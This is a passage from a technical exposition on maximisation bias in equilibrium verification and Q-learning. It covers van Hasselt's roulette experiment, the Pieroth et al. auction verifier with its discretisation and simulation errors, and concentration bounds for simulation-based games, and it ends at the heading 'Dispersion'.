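With two simulated opponents per value, the program must choose a single bid against both. If their bids are x₁ < x₂, it can beat both for an average profit of v − x₂, or beat only the lower bid for an average of (v − x₁)/2. It takes the larger of the two, or zero if neither is positive. Integrating over both opponents' bids and the bidder's value gives an estimated utility of 1/4, and the spurious gain falls from 1/8 to 1/12.

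### The expected maximum and the maximum expectation

The figures 7/24 and 1/6 are correct answers to two different questions. Let u(v, b, w) be the profit from bidding b with value v against an opponent with value w. For each v, the program with one simulated opponent estimates

E[sup u(v, b, w)],

where the supremum runs over bids b, and the expectation over w comes afterwards. This is the utility of a bidder who sees the opponent's bid before choosing its own. A real bidder has to choose first, so the best it can achieve is

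sup E[u(v, b, w)].

The first expression is never smaller than the second, because a bidder who sees the opponent's bid could ignore it. Decision analysts call the difference the expected value of perfect information. In the auction, this difference is 1/8 ex ante, which equals the spurious gain.

More simulations per value narrow the difference, because a single bid must then do well against all the simulated opponents at once, as it must against the real distribution. With any finite number of simulations, the program still adapts the bid to the opponents that happened to be drawn. Van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* (2010) explains that, in general, the highest estimate is an unbiased estimate of the expected maximum, and that the error comes from using it to estimate the maximum expected value.

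### Errors that accumulate over stages

In a game with several stages, the value of an action depends on what the player does later. Backward induction therefore starts at the last stage, where the program finds the action with the highest estimated utility. It treats that estimate as the value of reaching the stage and uses it to compare actions one stage earlier. The program repeats this at each stage, so the upward bias in each maximum carries over into the estimates for the stage before it.

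In a small example of how the biases combine, a player makes two decisions in a row, each between two actions. Every action has a true value of 0, but each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, independently of the others. At the second decision, the higher of the two estimates is −1 with probability 1/4, when both are −1, and +1 with probability 3/4. Its expectation is therefore 1/2, although the true value of the decision is 0.

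If both first-stage actions lead to the same second decision, their estimates include the same inflated value, so this inflation doesn't affect the choice between them. The first stage still adds its own bias of 1/2, which brings the estimated value of the whole game to 1 on average.

The bias is larger if each first-stage action leads to its own second decision, with separately estimated payoffs. The estimated total for a first-stage action is its own error plus the higher estimate from the decision that follows. This total is +2 with probability 3/8, 0 with probability 1/2 and −2 with probability 1/8. The program then takes the higher of two such totals, which is +2 with probability 39/64, 0 with probability 24/64 and −2 with probability 1/64. The expectation is 76/64, or about 1.19, which exceeds twice the single-stage bias by about 0.19. The excess arises because the second-stage maximum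 is noisy as well as biased, and the first-stage maximum selects from that noise too.

Later stages also tend to have fewer simulations per cell. A player who remembers earlier signals can condition its action on all of them, so the number of cells multiplies at each stage. With 16 signal cells at each of four stages, the final stage has 16⁴ = 65,536 combinations. A million simulated signal histories would average about 15 per combination, so backward induction starts from poorly estimated values.

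### Overestimation in Q-learning

Researchers have studied this accumulation most closely in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, is one of its standard methods. The program keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After it takes the action, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′, it moves the estimate part of the way towards the target

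r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learning rate determines how far the estimate moves.

The Q-learning target contains the highest of several noisy estimates, as in backward induction. But a Q-learning program may return to the same state repeatedly, so an inflated estimate can feed back into itself. If the maximum always exceeded the typical estimate by B, the estimates would settle too high by γB + γ²B + γ³B + … = γB/(1 − γ). For a discount factor of 0.95, this is 19 times B.

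#### The roulette experiment

Van Hasselt demonstrated the effect in 2010 with a simulated roulette table. The player could choose among 170 bets, such as a single number or a colour, or walk away with $0. Every bet cost $1 and lost 5.3 cents on average, except for one type that lost 7.9 cents. After each bet the player faced the same choices again, and the simulation ignored how much money the player had left. The discount factor was 0.95. Since the best plan is to leave, the true value of placing one bet and then acting optimally is the average loss on that bet.

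Each trial updated the estimates for all 171 actions, and van Hasselt averaged the results over ten experiments. He used two learning rates, 1/n and 1/n⁰·⁸, where n is the number of updates so far.

| Quantity | Value of placing a $1 bet |
|---|---|
| True value, for almost all bets | −$0.053 |
| Q-learning after 100,000 trials, learning rate 1/n | $22.63 to $22.67 |
| Q-learning after 100,000 trials, learning rate 1/n⁰·⁸ | $9.58 to $9.64 |

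The ranges are narrow, so a few badly estimated bets weren't responsible for the overestimation. Every bet looked far better than walking away, and a player who trusted the estimates would never have stopped betting. Van Hasselt's alternative chooses an action with one set of estimates and values it with another. In the same experiment, it approached the true values much faster.

The arithmetic of the updates helps explain why 100,000 trials were not enough. A $1 bet on a single number returns $36 with probability 1/38. If one such bet wins in the first trial, its estimate becomes $35, and in the next trial the target of every bet includes 0.95 × $35, or about $33. Such errors fade very slowly. If the estimates for all the bets are too high by the same amount e, their next targets are too high by 0.95e, so with a learning rate of 1/n, the nth update removes only 0.05e/n. Even without new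 noise, more than half of an error from the first trial would remain after 100,000 trials. With a rate of 1/n⁰·⁸, about a tenth would remain, which fits the lower estimates in the last row.

Van Hasselt also tested a small grid world, where the program had to get from one corner to the opposite one and received a random reward of −12 or +10 at each step. Q-learning earned much less per step than the alternative method, but after 10,000 steps the two methods' estimates of the starting position's value were about equally far from the truth. An estimated gain from deviating depends on the accuracy of such values, not on how well the program plays.

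#### How large the effect is

Thrun and Schwartz described overestimation in Q-learning in 1993. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) recounts their analysis of m actions whose estimates have random errors spread evenly between −ε and ε. The target can then be too high on average by up to γε(m − 1)/(m + 1), or about 0.82γε for ten actions. The maximum occurs when all the actions are equally good.

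Van Hasselt and colleagues added a lower bound that needs no assumption about where the errors come from. Suppose that m actions have the same true value, that the errors in their estimates add up to zero, and that the mean squared error is C. The highest estimate is then too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). With five actions and C = 1, the overestimate is at least 0.5. The bound holds for each set of estimates, not just on average. Errors from an ill-fitting model therefore have the same effect as random rewards.

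They also measured the effect in DQN, a version of Q-learning that stores its estimates in a neural network, on six Atari games. They compared the predicted values with the rewards the trained program then collected. The predictions consistently ended up too high, sometimes vastly so, even though the games were deterministic. In two games with extreme overestimation, the program's scores fell when the overestimation began.

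*Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) isolated the effect of the maximum by adding normal noise with mean zero to the estimates inside the Q-learning target. Learning was faster than with a target that averages over the actions the program would actually take, but the estimates settled above the optimal values. Such noise does not systematically raise an average, because positive and negative errors cancel.

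Theory on the size of the effect is still limited. Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025), in *ADDQ*, write that there is "little quantitative understanding" of it, and prove a lower bound for a simple case. One action leads to a second decision among k equally good actions, whose rewards are normal with standard deviation σ. After N samples of each, the bias that reaches the earlier state is at least

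γσ√(ln k) / √(πN ln 2).

For two actions this equals 0.56γσ/√N, exactly the maximisation bias of two tied options multiplied by the discount factor. For ten actions it gives 1.03γσ/√N, about a third below the exact figure of 1.54γσ/√N.

Döring and colleagues use the example to show how unequal noise can reverse a decision. The player first chooses between two sides, one with a positive true value and one with a negative true value. If the worse side has noisier rewards or more actions to choose from, its estimate is inflated more, and Q-learning may choose it. Inflating every estimate by the same amount would leave the choice unchanged. But any inflation in an estimated gain from deviating is an error in the result, because the analyst reports the estimate itself.

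The bias may also persist because high estimates are harder to correct than low ones. *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) derives separate limits on how long positive and negative errors can last. As in the proof of the maximisation bias, the highest estimate cannot be lower than the estimate for the truly best action, so the limit for negative errors only has to follow the errors of one fixed optimal policy. The limit for positive errors has to allow for any sequence of actions, because the action with the highest estimate can change at every step. The guaranteed rate of decay can therefore be slower for positive errors.

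Lee's result compares two upper bounds, so positive errors need not last longer in every run. On average over ten runs, they did last longer in a textbook example by Sutton and Barto, and Lee constructs other examples with the predicted asymmetry. *Analysis of approximate linear programming solution to Markov decision problem* (2025) also found substantial overestimation by Q-learning in Sutton and Barto's example. Van Hasselt's alternative method still had a small upward bias there.

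The most extensive measurements are in *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025), which tested Double DQN, a version of DQN that van Hasselt and colleagues designed to reduce overestimation. Averaged over five training runs per game, it still overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games, the exception being *Montezuma's Revenge*. Double DQN chooses actions with the current network and values them with an older copy of the same network, so the two sets of estimates share many of their errors. Nagarajan and colleagues instead trained two sets of estimates, which reduced overestimation in 42 of the 57 games and improved play in 47. Training the two sets on separate data reduced overestimation further, but the program then played slightly worse, and much worse when the two sets also came from entirely separate networks.

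## Simulation error and discretisation error in an equilibrium verifier

Searching a finite grid of strategies causes an error in the opposite direction to maximisation bias. If the true best response is not on the grid, the search misses part of its utility, and the estimated gain from deviating tends to be too low. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equilibrium Computation in Multistage Auctions and Contests* (Pieroth et al., *Management Science*, 2025) presents a verifier in which both errors arise. Pieroth and colleagues train neural networks to bid by having them play against each other, then run the verifier to estimate how much a bidder could still gain by changing strategy.

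### How the verifier works

To estimate one player's utility loss, the verifier holds the other players' strategies fixed and takes five steps:

1. It divides the range of each signal into cells and replaces the range of each action with a finite grid. A strategy on this grid is a step function, which takes the same grid action for every signal in a cell.
2. It draws a starting state of the game, including all the signals, and plays it out once for every grid action open to the player. At each later stage it draws the opponents' actions, records the cell of the player's new signal, and branches again over all the grid actions. It repeats this for M starting states.
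3. For every cell and action, it averages the player's utility over the simulated plays that pass through the cell.
4. Starting with the last stage, it picks the action with the highest average in each cell. It then moves back one stage, keeps the later choices fixed, and picks again.
5. It averages the resulting utilities over the first-stage cells, weighting each cell by its number of plays. From this it subtracts the average utility of the player's current strategy in a separate set of M plays.

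The auction in the running example has only one stage, so a small case can be worked by hand. Suppose there are two value cells, from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1, and a grid of four bids. The program simulates four plays, in which the bidder's values are 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 and the opponent's bids are 0.05, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.25.

| Bid | Average profit in the lower cell | Average profit in the upper cell |
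|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | −0.05 | 0.40 |

The program picks a bid of 0.1 in the lower cell and 0.3 in the upper one. Each cell has half the plays, so the estimated best-response utility is (0.10 + 0.50)/2 = 0.30. The true figure is 1/6, about 0.167.

When a game has more stages, the verifier has to work backwards. In the sequential auctions that Pieroth and colleagues study, a seller offers identical items one at a time to bidders who each want only one. With three bidders, two items and a first-price rule, the equilibrium is to bid a third of one's value for the first item and, after losing it, half of one's value for the second. For each draw of the three values, the verifier tries every first bid on the grid and, wherever the bidder loses, every second bid. It chooses a second bid for each combination of value, first bid and anything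 else the bidder has observed, and then uses these choices to compare the first bids. Because it tries every first bid, it also collects data on situations that a sensible bidder would rarely reach.

Each starting state provides one play for every possible step strategy, so all the strategies face the same simulated opponents. These common random numbers reduce the maximisation bias but do not remove it, because the estimate is still an in-sample maximum: the verifier estimates the best-response utility from the same plays it used to choose the strategy.

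The method needs a lot of computation because it branches at every stage. With K grid actions at each of T stages, M starting states produce M × Kᵀ simulated plays, although a program can skip some branches, such as the later bids of a player who has already dropped out. Eight million starting states and 64 grid actions give about 34 billion plays for two stages and about 140 trillion for four.

### Two errors with opposite signs

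Three utilities are needed to define the two errors:

- V is the highest true utility among the continuous strategies that the verifier is meant to cover;
- V_D is the highest true utility among the step strategies on the grid;
- V̂ is the verifier's estimate of the best-response utility.

Pieroth and colleagues then define

discretisation error = V − V_D,

simulation error = V_D − V̂.

Let U be the true utility of the player's current strategy. The verifier estimates it as U plus some baseline noise, which averages zero. Since V̂ equals V minus the two errors, the estimated loss is

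V̂ − (U + baseline noise) = (V − U) − discretisation error − simulation error − baseline noise.

The term V − U is the true loss, so

estimated loss = true loss − discretisation error − simulation error − baseline noise.

The simulation error is the true utility minus the estimate, so it is negative when the estimate is too high. Because this error is subtracted when computing the estimated loss, a negative error raises that loss. In the example with four plays, the best step strategy bids 0.1 in the lower cell and 0.4 in the upper one, and its true utility is 0.155. The discretisation error is 0.167 − 0.155 = 0.012, and the simulation error is 0.155 − 0.30 = −0.145. If the bidder already bids half its value and the baseline is exactly right, the estimated loss is 0 − 0.012 + 0.145 = 0.133.

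On average, the simulation error is the maximisation bias with its sign reversed. Writing B for the bias relative to the best strategy on the grid, the expected estimate is

true loss − discretisation error + B.

### Tests against known equilibria

Pieroth and colleagues tested the verifier on the two-stage, three-bidder auction described above. They used the equilibrium strategies, so the true loss was zero and any other estimate was an error. They varied the grid's fineness and the number of starting states. The verifier strongly overestimated the loss when there were few starting states, which they attribute to taking the maximum over simulated data. With many starting states, the estimate became slightly negative because only the discretisation error was left. Finer grids brought that error closer to zero.

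The main text of their 2024 revision gives 64 grid points per dimension and 2²¹ (about 2.1 million) starting states as the standard setting. The appendix gives 2²³ (about 8.4 million) starting states, as do Pieroth, Kohring and Bichler (2025) in *Technical Appendix for Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions*. Verification on a single graphics card took about two minutes for a two-stage game and about five hours for a similar four-stage game. For the four-stage auctions, they had to cut the grid to 16 points per dimension to fit the tree of possible plays into the card's memory.

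The grid also had to be coarse for statistical reasons if bidders see the price after each stage, which Pieroth and colleagues describe as the common assumption. With 16 cells for the value and for each of the three earlier prices, 2²³ starting states give an average of 128 plays for each of the 65,536 last-stage combinations. Using 64 cells would create almost 17 million combinations, with an average of half a play for each.

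They then verified the strategies that their networks had learned. Where a formula for the equilibrium exists, they also report the utility a player loses by using the learned strategy instead of the equilibrium strategy when all its opponents play the equilibrium. This measure compares two fixed strategies without maximising, so it has no maximisation bias. The next table gives averages over ten training runs. Each pair of figures lists REINFORCE first and PPO second, two standard algorithms that adjust a network to increase its simulated reward. In the second-price auctions, the winner of each item pays the second-highest bid.

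| Auction | Grid points per dimension | Loss against equilibrium opponents | Verifier's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, 1 stage | 64 | 0.0001, 0.0001 | 0.0003, 0.0003 |
| First-price, 2 stages | 64 | 0.0002, 0.0000 | 0.0013, 0.0003 |
| First-price, 4 stages | 16 | 0.0003, 0.0000 | −0.0005, −0.0016 |
| Second-price, 1 stage | 64 | 0.0001, 0.0002 | 0.0000, 0.0000 |
| Second-price, 2 stages | 64 | 0.0001, −0.0001 | 0.0033, 0.0020 |
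| Second-price, 4 stages | 16 | 0.0002, 0.0000 | 0.0050, 0.0039 |

In the running example, the auction in the first row, the learned bids differed from half the value by a root mean square of 0.0060 and 0.0047. A bid that is off by d lowers expected utility by 2d², so the learned strategies should lose about 0.00007 and 0.00004, which is consistent with the reported 0.0001.

In the four-stage first-price auction, the negative PPO estimate mentioned earlier had a standard deviation of 0.0010 across training runs. The standard error of the ten-run average is therefore about 0.0003, so the average is unlikely to be negative by chance. Since the true loss and the maximisation bias are both at least zero, the grid's discretisation error must have lowered the estimate by roughly 0.0016 or more.

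The second-price estimates are harder to interpret. In the four-stage auction they are 0.0050 and 0.0039, while the other measure is close to zero. Maximisation bias may not explain the whole difference, because the verifier measures the loss against the learned opponents, not against equilibrium opponents, and small mistakes by the learned opponents may create real opportunities. The two-stage auction provides some evidence for this. When Pieroth and colleagues trained a separate network for each bidder, the three bidders settled on unequal strategies, and the verifier estimated losses of only 0.0005 to 0.0009. The bias in that test, net of the discretisation error, can hardly have been larger than these estimates. If it was similar in the test with equal strategies, much of the 0.0033 and 0.0020 in the table is a real gain.

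### The convergence theorem

Pieroth and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the estimated loss is at least as large as the true loss in the limit of unlimited simulations and an infinitely fine grid. With 2ᴰ grid points per dimension and M starting states, the result is

lim(D→∞) lim(M→∞) estimated loss ≥ true loss.

The true loss here is relative to the best pure Lipschitz strategy. A pure strategy assigns one action to each signal. It is Lipschitz if, for some fixed constant L, the action changes by at most L times the change in the signal, which rules out jumps.

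In the inner limit, M grows while the grid stays fixed. Every cell that play can reach receives more and more plays, so its averages converge to the true utilities by the law of large numbers. The simulation error and the baseline noise both go to zero.

The outer limit concerns the grid. Suppose every signal and action range has length at most K. Within one cell, the signal varies by at most K/2ᴰ, so the action of a strategy with Lipschitz constant L varies by at most LK/2ᴰ. Rounding to the nearest grid action changes the action by at most K/2ᴰ. Some step strategy is therefore within K(1 + L)/2ᴰ of the Lipschitz strategy at every signal, and this bound halves each time D increases by one.

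The theorem also requires that a small change in strategy have only a small effect on utility. A slightly different first bid changes what the opponents see, which changes their bids, and so on through the later stages. Pieroth and colleagues therefore assume that signals, chance events and the opponents' strategies all depend on earlier actions in a Lipschitz way, and that the utility function is continuous. These assumptions let them bound how much the difference grows at each stage.

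The result is an inequality because step strategies can jump and Lipschitz strategies cannot, so the proof does not rule out that a step strategy might do better than every Lipschitz one. The last line of the published proof shows only that the limit of an absolute value is at least zero, which is true of any absolute value. However, the theorem follows from the signed identity. The simulation error and the baseline noise vanish, and the limit of the discretisation error is zero or negative, so subtracting it cannot take the estimate below the true loss.

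#### The order of the limits

The number of simulations, M, has to go to infinity before the grid is refined. If M stays fixed while the grid is refined, each simulated play eventually has a cell to itself, which in the running auction example produces the spurious gain of 1/8 calculated earlier, however large M is. A finer grid on its own can therefore increase the verifier's error, although the abstract of *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equilibrium Computation in Multistage Auctions and Contests* describes the error as decreasing with finer grids and larger samples. The theorem gives no rate, so an analyst cannot use it to work out how many simulations a particular grid needs, and guarantees for finite samples require different methods.

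#### Where the assumptions fail

Pieroth and colleagues use a simple game to show why the opponents' strategies must be continuous. A leader chooses a number, and a follower sees it and responds with 1 if the number is √2 and with −1 otherwise. The leader's utility is the follower's response, so the leader should choose √2. But a grid with spacing 1/2ᴰ has only rational points, so it never contains √2. The verifier therefore finds a best-response utility of −1 instead of 1, and the discretisation error is 2 however large D is.

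Auctions break the continuity assumption too. When a seller offers an indivisible item, raising a bid slightly can turn a losing bid into a winning one, so the profit from a single play jumps. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the sequential auctions on which Pieroth and colleagues tested the verifier, and they rely on the tests to argue that it works there. It may work there because averaging over the opponent's random bid smooths out the jumps. In the running auction, for example, the expected utility 2b(v − b) changes gradually with the bid.

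### Grid size and sample size

In the running auction, if the grid bids are a distance w apart, one of them is always within w/2 of the best bid. A bid that is off by d lowers expected utility by 2d², so the discretisation error is at most 2(w/2)² = w²/2.

Using the same bid throughout a value cell has a further cost. Let the cell have width h and midpoint m. A bid of b earns 2b(v − b) at value v, which averages 2b(m − b) over the cell, so the best single bid is m/2. At value v, this bid is off by (v − m)/2 and costs (v − m)²/2. The average of (v − m)² over the cell is h²/12, the variance of a uniform distribution of width h, so the average cost is h²/24. The two costs add up, and the discretisation error is at most

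h²/24 + w²/2.

With 64 value cells and bids 1/64 apart, this is about 0.0001. With 16 cells and bids 1/16 apart, it is about 0.002, close in size to the negative estimates for the four-stage first-price auction.

Halving both widths reduces these losses to a quarter. But halving h also halves the number of plays per cell, which increases the bias. The table below shows the trade-off for a bidder at the exact equilibrium, with 10,000 simulated plays in total and ten candidate bids in each cell, including the best one for that cell. The bias comes from the earlier formula for equally good options, with σ = 0.1.

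| Value cells | Plays per cell | Discretisation error | Maximisation bias | Expected estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.0417 | 0.0015 | −0.040 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 0.0104 | 0.0022 | −0.008 |
| 4 | 2,500 | 0.0026 | 0.0031 | +0.0005 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.0004 | 0.0049 | +0.004 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.000004 | 0.0154 | +0.015 |

The true gain is zero in every row. Moving from 10 cells to 100 reduces discretisation error by 0.0004 and increases the bias by about 0.010. In a real search the candidate bids are not equally good, so the bias figures are too high, especially for the larger cells, and the estimate would cross zero at a slightly finer grid.

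Refining the grid requires far more simulation in a game with several stages. Suppose the player receives one new signal at each of T stages and remembers the earlier ones. Doubling the number of grid points in every dimension multiplies the number of last-stage signal combinations by 2ᵀ, so the verifier needs 2ᵀ times as many starting states to keep the same number of plays per combination. The number of action sequences to try from each starting state also grows by a factor of 2ᵀ. The verifier therefore has to simulate 4ᵀ times as many plays, or 16 times as many for two stages and 256 times as many for four.

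### When the errors cancel

With four value cells, the expected estimate in the table is almost exactly right, but only because an error of 0.0026 in one direction offsets an error of 0.0031 in the other. An analyst who saw only the result might conclude that both the grid and the sample were adequate. Running more simulations would make the estimate negative, and using a finer grid would raise it.

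Cancellation can also hide a real loss. The maximisation bias and the discretisation error depend on the opponents' strategies, the grid and the number of simulations, but not on how well the tested player bids. With two cells, the expected estimate is −0.008 for a bidder who plays the equilibrium strategy. A bidder whose true loss against the same opponent is 0.008 would therefore have an expected estimate of zero.

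Something similar happened in Pieroth and colleagues' pricing game. Two firms with private costs sell the same product. The leader posts a price, which the follower sees before setting its own. The firm with the lower price serves the whole market, and the follower wins ties. Whenever the leader's price exceeds the follower's cost, the follower does best to match that price. Against an equilibrium leader, the learned follower strategies lost 0.0337 with REINFORCE and 0.0435 with PPO, out of an equilibrium utility of about 2.27. The verifier's loss estimates were −0.0129 and −0.0031. The two measures differ by 0.0466 for both algorithms, which points to a systematic error, although part of the difference may come from testing the follower against different leaders.

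Step strategies are poorly suited to this game. The follower has to set one price for each cell of leader prices, and it loses the sale whenever the leader's price is lower than its own. Unless its profit margin is narrower than the cell, it does best to match the lowest price in the cell, which gives up an average of h/2 per unit sold, where h is the cell width. This loss is proportional to h, whereas in the running auction it is proportional to h². The difference arises because the follower already knows the leader's price, so no uncertainty smooths the jump between winning and losing. If 128 cells covered prices from 0 to 1, the follower would give up about 0.004 per unit. It sells about nine units at these prices, so the loss per sale would be about 0.036, the same order of magnitude as the observed difference. The 2024 revision gives 128 grid points for this game, while the notation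 in the 2025 appendix implies 256.

Pieroth and colleagues interpret a negative estimate to mean that the learned strategy is better than the best step strategy on the grid. This is correct apart from random noise, and the maximisation bias makes the conclusion cautious, since the estimate would be even lower without it. However, a strategy can beat every strategy on the grid and still be far from a best response. When the two firms' costs were related, the follower's estimated loss fell as low as −0.0863. The grid must then have missed at least about that much utility, but we cannot tell from the estimate alone what share of the missed utility the learned strategy captured.

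Positive estimates are ambiguous in a different way. Pieroth and colleagues also tested an elimination contest, in which four players compete in pairs and the two winners meet in a final. When the players had related information about the value of the prize and the finalists saw each other's signals, the estimated losses were 0.0330 for REINFORCE and 0.0167 for PPO. The verifier used the same settings for both, so its errors were probably similar, and the difference of 0.016 probably reflects a real difference between the learned strategies. The 0.0167 common to both estimates could be a real loss, maximisation bias or both.

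An analyst can separate the errors by changing one setting at a time. With the grid fixed, more simulations reduce the bias, and the estimate approaches the true loss minus the discretisation error. Repeating this on finer grids shows how much the discretisation error contributes. Re-evaluating the chosen strategy on fresh simulations also exposes the bias.

Other verifiers are designed to give an upper bound on the loss instead of an estimate that can err in either direction. Bosshard and colleagues bound the loss over the whole continuous range of values in single-round auctions. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Sequential Auctions with Verification*, by Thoma, Bosshard and Seuken, gives an upper bound for auctions with several rounds. A valid upper bound can overstate the loss but can't understate it.

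## Guarantees that hold with high probability

Maximisation bias is an average over many runs of a verifier. An analyst who runs the verifier only once needs to know that, with probability at least 1 − δ for some small δ, the estimated gain from that run lies within a stated distance of the true gain.

### Finitely many actions

Take one fixed action whose payoff always lies in a range of width c. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits the chance that the average X of N independent payoffs misses the true expected utility μ by ε or more:

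P(|X − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nε²/c²).

The range is all that the analyst has to know about the distribution. To cover K actions, we can add the union bound, by which the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. The chance that any of the K estimates misses by ε is then at most K times the right-hand side. Setting this equal to δ and solving for N gives

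N = c² ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²).

Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the program compares 64 bids. To keep the error on every bid to at most 0.01, with a failure probability of 0.05, it needs about 39,000 simulations. A single bid would need about 18,000 and a million bids about 88,000, so the number of simulations N grows slowly with the number of actions. Halving the error bound ε quadruples N. The union bound holds whatever the dependence between the errors, so all 64 bids can share the same simulated opponents.

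If every estimate is within ε of the truth, the highest estimate is within ε of the highest true utility, because no estimate can exceed that utility by more than ε and the best action's estimate is at most ε below it. The baseline can also be off by ε, so every estimated gain is within 2ε of the true gain, or 0.02 in the example. Estimating the gain to within 0.01 takes about 157,000 simulations.

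A verifier that only needs an upper bound on the loss can use fewer simulations, and the number required doesn't depend on K. Let X₁ be the estimate for the truly best action and Y the estimate for the baseline. The highest estimate is at least X₁, so the estimated gain is at least X₁ − Y. If X₁ is at most ε too low and Y is at most ε too high, the true gain is at most the estimated gain plus 2ε. Because these conditions involve only two fixed actions, 18,000 simulations are enough whether the program searches 64 bids or a million. The proof of the maximisation bias uses the same inequality, max Xₖ ≥ X₁. The union bound over all K actions is needed to ensure that the estimate is not far above the true gain. Both arguments assume that the strategies were fixed before the simulations, so a program can't reuse the opponents on which it trained them.

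### Simulation-based games

In a simulation-based game, payoffs come from a noisy simulator rather than a formula. Researchers usually restrict each player to a few strategies, simulate every combination, and solve the resulting payoff table, which they call the empirical game. In *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018) studied versions of the Go program AlphaGo and the strategies of people playing Colonel Blotto on Facebook this way. They proved that if every entry in the table is within ε of the true payoff, an equilibrium of the empirical game is a 2ε-equilibrium of the real one.

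Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, added a guarantee that no true equilibrium is missed. A true equilibrium has a true gain of zero, so its estimated gain is at most 2ε, and an analyst who keeps every profile with an estimated gain of up to 2ε keeps all the true equilibria. Some other profiles will also pass because of noise, but none of them has a true gain above 4ε.

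When samples are small, the tolerance lets in many profiles that are not equilibria. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, a survey by Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), shows this with 100 random auction games, each with 27 strategy profiles. With 100 samples per profile, many profiles that were not equilibria passed as approximate equilibria, and their number fell steadily as the samples grew to 1,000.

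Learning a whole table takes far more simulation than checking one profile. Two players with 64 actions each have 4,096 profiles and 8,192 payoffs. With the same ε and δ as before, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound require about 63,000 simulations per profile, or 260 million in total. Areyan Viqueira and colleagues reduce this by sampling in rounds. After each round, the program computes the current ε and drops every profile with an estimated gain above 2ε, since it can't be an equilibrium unless the bound has failed. In their experiments, this method needed far less data than sampling every profile equally, and its error rates were as good or better.

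Another saving comes from the variance. Hoeffding's inequality has to allow for the largest variance that fits into the range, c²/4, and most payoffs vary less. The survey gives a version based on Bennett's inequality, in which σ² is the largest variance of any payoff:

N = 2 ln(2K/δ) × (σ²/ε² + c/(3ε)).

For a bidder with value 0.8 in the running auction, the riskiest bid is about 0.165, with a variance of 0.089. With 64 bids and an error of 0.01, the formula gives about 14,500 simulations instead of 39,000. In practice the analyst has to estimate the variance, which reduces the saving.

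Areyan Viqueria and colleagues also tried a bound that doesn't use the number of payoffs. The program gives each simulated play a random plus or minus sign, averages the signed payoffs for every entry in the table, and takes the largest average in absolute value, called a Rademacher average. It is large if the table is varied enough that some entry's payoffs line up with the random signs by chance. Entries that rise and fall together behave almost like a single entry, so the bound is tighter under common random numbers. But the bound also has a large fixed term, so at δ = 0.1 it can only beat the union bound in tables with more than about 50 million entries.

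Even the variance-based bound can be very loose. In the survey's example, a two-player auction game small enough to solve exactly, payoffs have a range of 28 and a largest variance of 13.7. With 20 samples per profile, the error bound is 5.63 per payoff, but a player could gain only 0.01 in the true game by deviating from the empirical game's equilibrium.

The survey compares this with bootstrapping, a method that Wiedenbeck and co-authors proposed for such games in 2014. The program redraws 20 payoffs per profile, with replacement, from those it already has, and recomputes the gain in the new table. Fifty repetitions gave a mean gain of 0.24 and a 95 per cent level of 0.72, which is far tighter than the guarantee but still well above 0.01. Maximisation bias can account for the direction of this error. The profile was an exact equilibrium of the original table, so its gain there was zero,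 and every positive gain in a redrawn table comes from taking a maximum over noisy payoffs. Wiedenbeck and co-authors found that the bootstrap was often well calibrated. However, it has no guarantee, and Areyan Viqueria and colleagues warn that it can be too optimistic when payoffs are skewed or include outliers.

### Continuous bids and pseudo-dimension

A bidder who can choose any number between 0 and 1 has infinitely many actions, so the simple union bound is useless. But most of these actions are nearly interchangeable on a finite sample. In a first-price auction, two bids with no simulated opponent bid between them win and lose against the same simulated bids.

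Pseudo-dimension measures how varied a family of functions is. Here the family has one utility function for each combination of value and bid, and each function gives the profit against any opponent bid. The family shatters a set of opponent bids if each bid can be given a fixed profit threshold such that, for every way of labelling the bids "above" or "below", some function in the family has profits on the labelled sides of all the thresholds. The pseudo-dimension d is the size of the largest set that the family can shatter.

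In the first-price auction, two opponents are possible. Let them bid 0.1 and 0.2, with thresholds of 0.3 and 0.1.

| Value | Bid | Profit against 0.1 (threshold 0.3) | Profit against 0.2 (threshold 0.1) | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | above, above |
| 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0 | above, below |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | below, above |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | below, below |

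*Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik, 2019) proves that the pseudo-dimension of the first-price auction for one item is exactly 2. The number of bidders makes no difference, because only the highest rival bid matters. To rule out a pseudo-dimension of 3, the proof considers three possible values of that bid, each with its own profit threshold, and shows that at least one combination of profits above and below the thresholds is impossible. Suppose the threshold for the largest value is positive. To earn more than this threshold, the bidder has to beat the largest value, and therefore all three, so it earns the same profit against each. That profit can be above the lower of the other two thresholds and below the higher one, but never the reverse. If the threshold for the largest value is zero or negative, the same argument applies to profits below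 it, which require winning at a loss.

A family with pseudo-dimension d can label N simulated opponents in at most about (eN/d)ᵈ of the 2ᴺ possible ways. The logarithm of that number, d ln(eN/d), replaces ln K in the error bounds. With d = 2 and a million simulated opponents, it is about 28, as if the bidder were choosing from about two trillion separate actions.

### Dispersion

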